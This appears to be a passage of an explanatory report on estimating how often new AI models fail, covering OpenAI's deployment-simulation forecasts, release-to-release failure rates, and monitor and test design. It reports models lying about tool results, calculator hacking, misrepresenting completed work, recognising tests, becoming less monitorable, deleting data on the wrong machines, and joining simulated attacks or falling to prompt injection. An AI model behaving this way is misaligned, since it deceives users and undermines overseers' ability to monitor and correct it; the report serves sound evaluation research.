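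The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in 2026, required a new full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) of the last fully assessed model, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Below that threshold, the old assessment carried over. Anthropic measured the change from the last full assessment, which kept a series of small steps from adding up unnoticed. But the threshold was based on capability and accumulated improvement, so a small training change could weaken a safeguard without triggering a new assessment.

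### What could justify the assumption

Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. The strongest is that the only change is an added protection. If a developer keeps the same model and adds a filter that can only block its outputs, every harmful output that gets through would also have got through before, unless the filter has some unexpected side effect or people start using the model differently.

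A newly trained model doesn't have this property, even if its developer added training against every known failure. Improving one part of a system can also make the whole system worse. Suppose an old model attempts 100 harmful actions in a million jobs and a monitor stops 90 percent of them, so 10 get through. A better-trained model attempts only 50, but they are harder to recognize, so the monitor stops only 60 percent and 20 get through.

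The remaining kinds of evidence are weaker. A developer can point to better methods or repaired faults, but Salako and colleagues note that methods that are better on average sometimes produce a bad system, and repairs sometimes introduce faults. They suggest basing confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule described earlier, reaching 95 percent takes 18 replacements in a row without an increase in failures, or more than three years of releases at the pace of recent ChatGPT models. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure for bug fixes, since programmers succeed more often than not. With 10 percent doubt about the old system, that would leave only 40 percent confidence in the new one.

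A developer could more easily defend the weaker assumption that the new model fails at most r times as often as the old one. The doubts add up as before, but the limit becomes r × b. Under the drift model described earlier, with a typical step of 0.5 in the logarithm of the rate, the developer could be 95 percent sure that one release multiplies the rate by at most 2.3. It could then be 85 percent sure that the new rate is below 2.3b. After five releases, adding the doubts gives 65 percent confidence in a limit of about 61b. If the steps are independent, the drift model gives 85 percent confidence in a limit of 6.3b. The 61b limit is much higher because it assumes nothing about how successive changes are related.

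The developer also needs a separate assumption about use. Littlewood and colleagues assume that the replacement does the same job in the same environment, and they show that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and the environment changes. Their example of what can go wrong is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight was more demanding for the unit than expected, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996. With a new AI model, both the system and its use usually change, because people give the new model harder tasks. If the developer is 95 percent sure about the model and 95 percent sure about its use, the 85 percent in the first example falls to 80.

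### Who checks the stated confidence

Salako and colleagues warn that it is unethical and dangerous for an assessor to pick whichever form of the assumption gives the most favorable result. An outside reviewer can require the developer to commit to the confidence figure, and the reasons for it, before testing starts, as with a discount on old data.

For common failures, the reviewer can also check the figures afterwards. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of failure and is 95 percent sure that each is no more frequent than before should expect about one to increase. If the categories are independent, five or more would increase only about 0.3 percent of the time, so a release with five clear increases would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Under the same assumption, the chance that none of the 20 has become more frequent is only 36 percent, so the developer can't be as confident about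 the whole release as about each category.

Nobody can check the figure for a severe failure in this way before the failure occurs, but a developer can limit how much depends on that figure. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes releasing a new type of system on a small scale and expanding as safe operation accumulates, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. For an AI model, the first stage could be a few customers with close monitoring. This limits the damage if the new model is worse, but the early stages may not reveal how people who don't yet have access would misuse it.

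## The case for reusing old conversations instead of old failure rates

A model's failure rate depends on what people ask it and on how often it fails at each kind of request. Pooling, discounting and the no-worse-than assumption all carry both over from the old model. But a new release mainly changes how the model answers, while most users keep asking much the same questions. On this view, the old conversations are worth keeping, but the developer can discard the old answers and have the new model write its own.

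In symbols, let D(h) be the share of conversations of kind h, and f(h) the chance that the model fails in one of them. The failure rate is the sum over all kinds of conversation,

Σ D(h) · f(h).

The previous-rate baseline reuses both D and f, while deployment simulation reuses only D and measures f on the new model. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are about medication and the old model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 50 of them, or 20 failures per 100,000 conversations. If training has cut the 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, replaying the old conversations with the new model gives the correct rate of 5 per 100,000 before release, while the baseline still gives 20. If people also ask the new model about medication twice as often, the true rate is 10 and the simulation's estimate of 5 is too low, because it assumes that usage hasn't changed.

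### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old release. They delete everything after each message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then settle on a grading prompt for each category, and another model uses it to count the failures. The failure rate in these simulated replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

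The simulation covers one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote any earlier replies. It therefore misses how a user and the new model might adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The researchers used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine cover deceptive or evasive behavior, such as inventing a tool's result. Forecasting all 20 categories for each of the three later releases gives 60 forecasts to compare with outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the researchers made only the 20 for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes.

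Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models recognizing tests. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that when researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

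### Predicting changes

Across the 60 pairs, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets the order roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published category rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. The median error is also nearly the same, with both methods typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

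Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is a more demanding test of the simulation. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of hard test prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, 13 of the 27 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54 percent).

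Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten cases, the hard prompts were right on seven and the simulation on nine. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right on 20 and the hard prompts on 16. The simulation was probably better, but 13 cases is a small sample, and several come from the same category in successive releases.

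The hard prompts are also a poor guide to how common a failure is, because OpenAI chose them for their difficulty. To turn results on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

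### The test against the old rates

The previous-rate baseline was harder to beat. The data did not support the study's main hypothesis that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failures more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates did. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual counts. They calculated that if the two methods were equally good, with each category as likely to favor one as the other, the simulation would do at least this well 66 percent of the time. This result is no evidence for the simulation, but it doesn't show that the old rates are better either.

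The table gives the number of failures per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 categories. "Fabricated facts" means the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. "Confirmation hacking" means it asks needless questions instead of doing the task.

| Category | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulated forecast | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
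| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score depends mostly on common failures. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 hurt the simulation's score about forty times as much as underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded. Excluding lying about tools, whose rate it predicted almost exactly, would have made its deficit two and a half times as large. A test whose result depends on so few categories could easily miss a moderate advantage.

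Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the old rate in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, this way of sorting favors the simulation, because the first group includes only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor. The developer also can't sort categories this way before release.

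Before release, a developer can see how far the forecast departs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer to the actual rate in four of them. When the simulation predicted a large change, a developer would therefore have done about as well by using the old rate. Much of this is due to a fault in the simulation, which underestimated the new model's rate for some failures regardless of the old rate.

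A developer can correct for that fault by also replaying the old conversations with the old model. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a decrease of 3 percent. Applying that decrease to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5.

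Over the nine categories of disallowed content that have both simulated rates, this combined method is typically off by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine categories from one release are too few to establish this ranking, and the comparison was not part of the registered tests. Still, it suggests that a developer who replays old conversations should keep the old failure rates too.

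### The registration and its corrections

Williams and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They first filed on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed new forecasts with the same categories, hypotheses and tests. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were therefore blind to the outcomes but made after the model was in use.

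After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation. One had weakened the forecasts from the hard prompts. In the other, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values at each stage, where a low value supports the simulation.

| Stage | Against the old rates | Against the hard prompts |
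| --- | --- | --- |
| First forecasts, March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The mistyped rate explains essentially all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The corrected result against the hard prompts is still below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers do not call it confirmatory because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

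The paper has reported the failed test since its first version in June 2026. OpenAI's announcement from the same day describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered without mentioning the revision. It also reports that the simulation was substantially better than both alternatives on categories that changed, but omits the overall test against the old rates. Someone who read only the announcement would think too highly of the method.

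### Calculator hacking, found and then underestimated

The main advantage of replaying old conversations over reusing old failure rates is that replaying them can reveal new kinds of failure. GPT-5 had no record of calculator hacking, but its users had asked questions that needed arithmetic, and GPT-5.1 misused the browser when it answered them. Williams and colleagues audited these replies in hindsight and concluded that the audit would have found the problem before release.

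This is a single success on an easy case. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study, and the researchers already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, but this finding applies only to behaviors that occur in at least about 3 per 100,000 replies. A new failure at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assume their audit would catch anything that appears at least ten times. Nobody has tested that assumption on a range of new failures.

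The simulation was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, while the old rate was only about three times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. This made the users' requests match those in deployment, so any remaining difference from the actual rate came from the simulation's software and tools. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed it.

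The other source of error is the change in conversations between releases. The study isolated it by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations, using the same simulation for both. Without errors from the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with about five for the old rates, which was for extremism. This is the study's best evidence that what people ask changes less than how models answer, although it covers only one transition between two similar models.

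The researchers drew conversations from a long stretch of the old model's use. They later suspected that using only the most recent ones would have been better, since failure rates also changed within a release. But OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions during that period, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the change in failure rates came from users.

A developer can use the forecast errors to decide how much weight to give a simulated rate as a prior. For GPT-5.4, the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast rates was 0.87. By the drift formula given earlier, a prior centered on the forecast should have a weight of about 0.9 failures, or 2.8 if calculator hacking is excluded. A prior centered on the old rates should have a weight of 1.3, or 1.4 without calculator hacking. If the repaired simulation no longer makes errors like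 the one for calculator hacking, its forecasts could deserve about twice the weight of the old rates. Even so, a few observed failures would outweigh that prior.

### How conversations age

If users' requests change more slowly than models' failure rates, conversations from several models ago should still be useful for testing new models. One way to check is with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

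Predictions from the conversations that were two to three years old were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, about 40 percent more than the 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Age may not explain the whole gap, because people who volunteer to publish their chats probably ask about different things from ordinary users. The old conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

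The study shows that old conversations keep much of their value, but it doesn't directly show that they keep more than old failure rates do, because it didn't test how well the rates of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would have predicted those of GPT-5.4. For some failures the comparison is easy. Neither older model's record could have included a rate for calculator hacking, for example, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed this behavior about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use.

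Sheahan and Carroll used a slightly different set of models and categories and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Most of the error came from six categories tied to tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat has few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello.

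Old conversations stay useful longer for some kinds of requests than for others. People still ask for stories, recipes and advice as they did in 2023, so a developer can test a new model on those requests with old data. But few people in 2023 asked a chatbot to repair a codebase over several hours. As that kind of use grows, a larger share of a new model's failures will come from requests with only a short record.

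### Replaying jobs that use tools

A reply in a chat depends on little more than the conversation. A coding agent's next step also depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands, which may have changed since the original job. Rebuilding all of that is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

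Williams and colleagues tried a third option, using another model to generate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI's own staff. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a job and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one in only 11.6 percent of cases. They then gave the simulating model a copy of the code from the time of the job, the original transcript, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

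GPT-5.4 could not tell the endings apart, but the failure rates could still be wrong. A tool response can look plausible and still lead the new model away from a mistake it would make in real use. The original transcript also helps less when the new model takes a different route, and a more capable model will probably do so more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, provides some direct evidence. Its simulation of internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, would more often than GPT-5.5 take serious actions that users would object to. OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted deleted, so it deleted data on three others. But some of the jobs that OpenAI replayed in the simulation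 came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test partly used the new model's own conversations.

### Rare failures and new uses

Replaying conversations can find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rate for this oversampling. This would help find rare failures, but only in situations that the old conversations include.

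Most failures that need new abilities belong to that second group, because people rarely ask a model to do what it can't do. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for very long tasks that OpenAI had given to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests. In this case, the relevant conversations existed only after people had started using the model.

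The method also relies on the grader. For the misalignment categories, the grader reads the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, and some failures are hard to recognize without the reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning in the WildChat replies, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, though the difference could be due to chance. Reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behavior. If a new model's reasoning reveals less than the old one's, the grader may count fewer failures even when there are just as many. The check after release would not reveal this, because it uses the same grader.

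### Later releases and outside evidence

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has not yet published another full comparison of forecasts with outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the simulation "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, and it said it would make such checks a priority for later releases. Even sensible improvements will prevent the method from building up a record if each new version makes the previous forecasts impossible to check.

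The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which removes some of the bias that made the GPT-5.4 forecasts less accurate. On average, they predict about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 as from GPT-5.5, but 40 percent more sexual content and about 30 percent fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI counts a change as significant at p < 0.1 and does not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a significant change by chance. Some of the four significant changes it reports in ChatGPT use may therefore not be real.

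OpenAI also tested the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures don't include the effect of changes in what users ask, which could add to the error of a real forecast or partly cancel it. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulation had nearly missed this behavior in GPT-5.4.

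All the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from OpenAI, which built the models, the simulation and the graders, and which benefits if regulators and customers trust its forecasts. Its researchers published a failed test and two corrections that weakened their own case, which makes their other results more believable. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis without ChatGPT's private conversations. They can use WildChat to compare models, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 15 models from four companies. Only a company with records of real use, however, can check whether the predicted rates were right.

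No other developer appears to have published a replication. The most similar work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. Nubank uses the simulation to choose which version to develop further, but decides whether to deploy it based on live evaluation with customers. Nubank doesn't claim that the simulation reproduces real use perfectly, and its results don't show whether replayed conversations can predict a failure rate.

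## How far failure rates move between model releases

Past failure data can inform the estimate for a new model only if failure rates stay fairly similar from one release to the next. OpenAI's published rates show how similar they have been for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues applied the same categories and graders to four releases, and their appendix gives the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content per 100,000 replies in real use.

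| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
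| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The four models are consecutive releases of OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so GPT-5.4's predecessor is GPT-5.2.

The failure rate for hate more than tripled with GPT-5.1, fell by half with GPT-5.2 and then doubled again. The rate for sexual content fell by a quarter, then doubled over the next two releases. The rate for self-harm hardly changed until GPT-5.4, when it fell by about a quarter.

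These rates follow no simple trend. Only three of the nine categories moved in the same direction at every release. Self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing fell, and graphic violence rose. If every change were a coin toss between up and down, a category would move the same way three times in a row with probability 1/4, so about two of the nine would do so by chance.

Forecasting that each failure rate would repeat its previous percentage change would have been less accurate for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 than assuming no change. Excluding extremism, which has very few failures, the first method would typically have been off by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 1.5. These factors come from the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. A simple average of all earlier releases would also have been off by a factor of 1.5. It was more accurate than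 assuming no change for GPT-5.2 but less accurate for GPT-5.4, so these data don't favor either a short window of past releases or a long one.

### What a predecessor's record is worth

The drift formula given earlier converts the typical change between releases into a prior weight. Williams and colleagues don't make this calculation, but the rates they published are enough to do it.

The first step is to take the natural logarithm of the ratio of each model's failure rate to its predecessor's. For hate, the three results are 1.20, −0.76 and 0.78. Squaring them removes the sign and gives 1.45, 0.58 and 0.62. The average of all 24 squares, from three transitions in each of the eight categories other than extremism, is 0.302.

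Some of that is counting noise. If the samples contain j and k failures, chance adds about 1/j + 1/k to the squared change. With the 200,000 or so conversations that the paper lists for each, GPT-5.1 would have about 11 self-harm failures and GPT-5.2 about 10, and chance would add about 0.19. Averaged over the 24 changes, the noise is 0.071. Subtracting it gives

s² = 0.302 − 0.071 = 0.231,

so s is 0.48, and a release typically multiplies or divides a failure rate by about 1.6. The most that a predecessor's record can be worth is then

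1 / (exp(0.231) − 1) ≈ 3.9 failures.

A record with only ten failures in it would be worth 2.6.

The true worth could be somewhat lower, because the samples may have been larger than the paper lists. GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 would be a fifth of a failure in 200,000 conversations. If the samples were large enough to make noise negligible, the worth would be at most 2.8 failures.

The small number of releases is a larger source of uncertainty. If the 24 changes were independent and their logarithms normally distributed, a 90 percent confidence interval for the ceiling would run from about 1.8 to 7.3 failures. But the changes are not independent, so the real interval is wider. Failure rates for hate, harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose with GPT-5.4.

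The ceiling depends heavily on which releases are compared. Failure rates typically changed by a factor of 2.0 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which gives a ceiling of 1.6 failures for GPT-5's record. They changed by a factor of about 1.4 in each of the next two transitions, which gives ceilings of 9.7 and 8.3 failures. A developer who had measured only those two transitions would be far too confident if the next release changed rates as much as GPT-5.1 did.

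Leaving out extremism also raises the estimate. With extremism included, a predecessor's record is worth only one to two failures, depending on how much noise the analyst subtracts. The 17.9-fold rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 accounts for over 40 percent of the total squared change, and GPT-5's rate probably comes from about one failure, so there is good reason to leave that rise out. But extremism rose more than fivefold again with GPT-5.4, which is unlikely to be chance. A developer estimating a rare failure should therefore use the lower estimate.

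The formula assumes that failure rates drift, with changes accumulating over successive releases, and these data can also be used to test that. With the same eight categories and noise correction, rates typically differed by a factor of 1.6 between adjacent releases, 1.5 between releases two apart, and 2.5 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are three apart. The drift model predicts 1.6, 2.0 and 2.3. Over two releases, rates tended to move back toward their earlier values, which is a modest argument for keeping older releases in the pool. This pattern may not hold, because there are only 16 comparisons two releases apart and eight three releases apart.

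### Deception moved more than disallowed content

The appendix gives rates for the other categories only for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Nine of these categories cover deception, evasion and related behavior, and their rates changed very unevenly. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and calculator hacking also tripled. Claims to be working in the background fell by half, from 16.0 to 8.3. Concealing uncertainty (244 to 247) and misrepresenting completed work (256 to 259) barely changed.

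Over these nine categories, the typical factor was 2.3, and GPT-5.2's record would have been worth about one failure. One category covers cases where the model states in its reasoning that it is being tested, which is arguably not a failure. Without that category, the record would have been worth 1.5 failures. For the same transition, the record would have been worth 8.3 failures over the eight categories of disallowed content. A developer who applied the same discount to both groups would trust the old rates too much for deception and too little for disallowed content.

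A developer could have made this mistake with GPT-5.4. From the first two transitions in the eight categories, it would have estimated a typical step of 0.54 and been 90 percent sure that each new rate would be within a factor of 2.4 of the old one. That range should miss two of the 20 categories on average. It would have missed six:

- extremism
- encouragement of emotional reliance
- lying about tools
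- calculator hacking
- confirmation hacking
- stated awareness of being tested

If the categories were independent, six or more misses would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

Several rates barely moved while others changed by a factor of three or more, so a normal distribution with one typical step size describes neither group well. A mixture prior would fit these data better, but the developer would still have to choose the mixture's starting weights, and one transition between releases is very little evidence for choosing them.

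### How soon new data outweigh the record

The ChatGPT prior has a weight of 3.9 failures, similar to the 2.5 in the nuclear prior for motor-operated valves, even though the valve record came from fifteen years of nearly stable equipment. The weights reflect variation between plants for the valves and variation between releases for ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT prior loses influence much sooner than the valve prior does. If the old model failed 20 times per 100,000 replies, 3.9 failures correspond to about 20,000 replies. Once a developer has graded more replies than that from the new model, they count for more than the old record. OpenAI's two-week GPT-5.4 sample was about 35 times that size.

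Past failure data still narrows the estimate considerably before a new model is released. With a typical step of 0.48 in the natural log of the rate, an old rate of 20 failures per 100,000 gives a 90 percent range of about 9 to 44 for the new one. Drift also raises the mean of the estimate slightly, to 22. This range is narrow enough to guide a developer that would accept 50 failures per 100,000 but not 100, though too wide for one that needs to know whether the rate is above or below 20.

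For a failure that occurs once in a million replies, a weight of 3.9 corresponds to almost 4 million replies, more than five times the GPT-5.4 sample. But a developer's record probably wouldn't support that weight, because a sample of the same size from the old model would contain less than one failure on average.

### Variation within a release

Failure rates also changed while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each release, excluding weeks with unusually few conversations. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between releases were larger.

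Taken at face value, this means that much of the usual change in failure rates would have happened without a new model. A developer should therefore be less confident about the failure rate in a particular week than about the rate for a release as a whole. For example, if weekly variation were as large as the typical step between releases, the predecessor's record would count for as much as 1.7 observed failures when predicting one week, instead of 3.9.

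There are two reasons for caution. First, weekly samples are small, so chance affects them more. GPT-5's conversations cover about 14 weeks, and if 200,000 of them were spread evenly, each week would contain fewer than two replies graded as hate. One more or one fewer such reply would change the weekly rate by more than half. Second, OpenAI sometimes changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods.

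Instructions can greatly change a model's failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models worked with simulated email, sales and project software. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as leaking data or making unauthorized purchases, in 18.8 percent of cases. When OpenAI added its usual instructions about asking for confirmation, the figure fell to 8.0 percent. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra took part in attacks on simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. The same model did so in 2 of 500 runs when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

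These tests deliberately put the models in difficult situations, so an ordinary update to ChatGPT's instructions would probably have a smaller effect. But the tests show that a release's name is not enough to identify the system whose failures a developer has counted. OpenAI also updates models without changing their names, and it published a separate safety report for its August updates to GPT-5.6. A useful failure record would give the model, the date and the instructions in use.

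### Longer series from tests

OpenAI's system cards report some failures across more releases, but mostly in tests. The next table gives failure rates in percent for six GPT models, which the column headings identify by version number. The first two rows, from the GPT-5.6 card, cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The hard-prompt results come from the GPT-5.5 card.

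The figures in the last two rows are secondhand. AIgazine took the rates of major errors on prompts meant to resemble real conversations from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. The hallucination rates come from *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), which cites Mashable's report of OpenAI's figures.

| Test | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection through connected apps | – | 35.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
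| Injection through search and function calls | – | 57.7 | 43.2 | 30.3 | – | 9.0 |
| Hard prompts, harassment | – | 29.4 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Hard prompts, hate | – | 19.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 13.2 | – |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 | – | – | – |
| Hallucinations without browsing | 16.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | – | – | – |

Failure rates for prompt injection show a steady downward trend, unlike the production rates. For attacks through search and function calls, projecting the decline from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 over two more releases would have given a failure rate of about 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual rate was 9 percent, much closer to that projection than to GPT-5.4's 30 percent. For attacks through connected apps, pooling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would have given an average of 19 percent, almost a hundred times GPT-5.4's actual rate.

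It is easier to keep lowering the failure rate on a fixed set of known attacks, since a developer can keep training against attacks of that type. Real attackers change their methods, so the failure rate in actual use may not have fallen as far. By September, OpenAI had dropped both prompt-injection tests because recent models passed them almost every time.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of major factual errors rose by a fifth, but the hallucination rate without browsing fell by a quarter. A developer therefore needs to use the measure closest to the failure it wants to predict. Changes between releases were modest on both measures, at most a factor of about 1.5.

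The size of the change also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. On conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer, so each answer had more chances to include an error.

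On the hard prompts, failure rates typically changed by a factor of 1.7 from one release to the next in the seven categories where every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 had some failures. This is the same factor as in production before subtracting noise. A new model can also fail in a category where earlier models had no failures. In an eighth category, extremism, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had no failures on these prompts, but GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5 percent of them.

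### Breaks in the series

Comparisons across system cards can be misleading even when the test has the same name. For the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, Williams and colleagues report a failure rate of 16.3 percent for GPT-5.1, using results from the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026. The GPT-5.5 card of April lists 1.0 percent for the same model. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models and may differ slightly from earlier cards, but this difference is larger than nearly all the changes between releases.

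Such a revision can also reverse the direction of a change. In the March results, the failure rate for hate on the hard prompts rose from 2.1 percent for GPT-5.2 to 5.7 percent for GPT-5.4. In the April results, the rate fell from 7.3 to 5.7 percent between the same two models.

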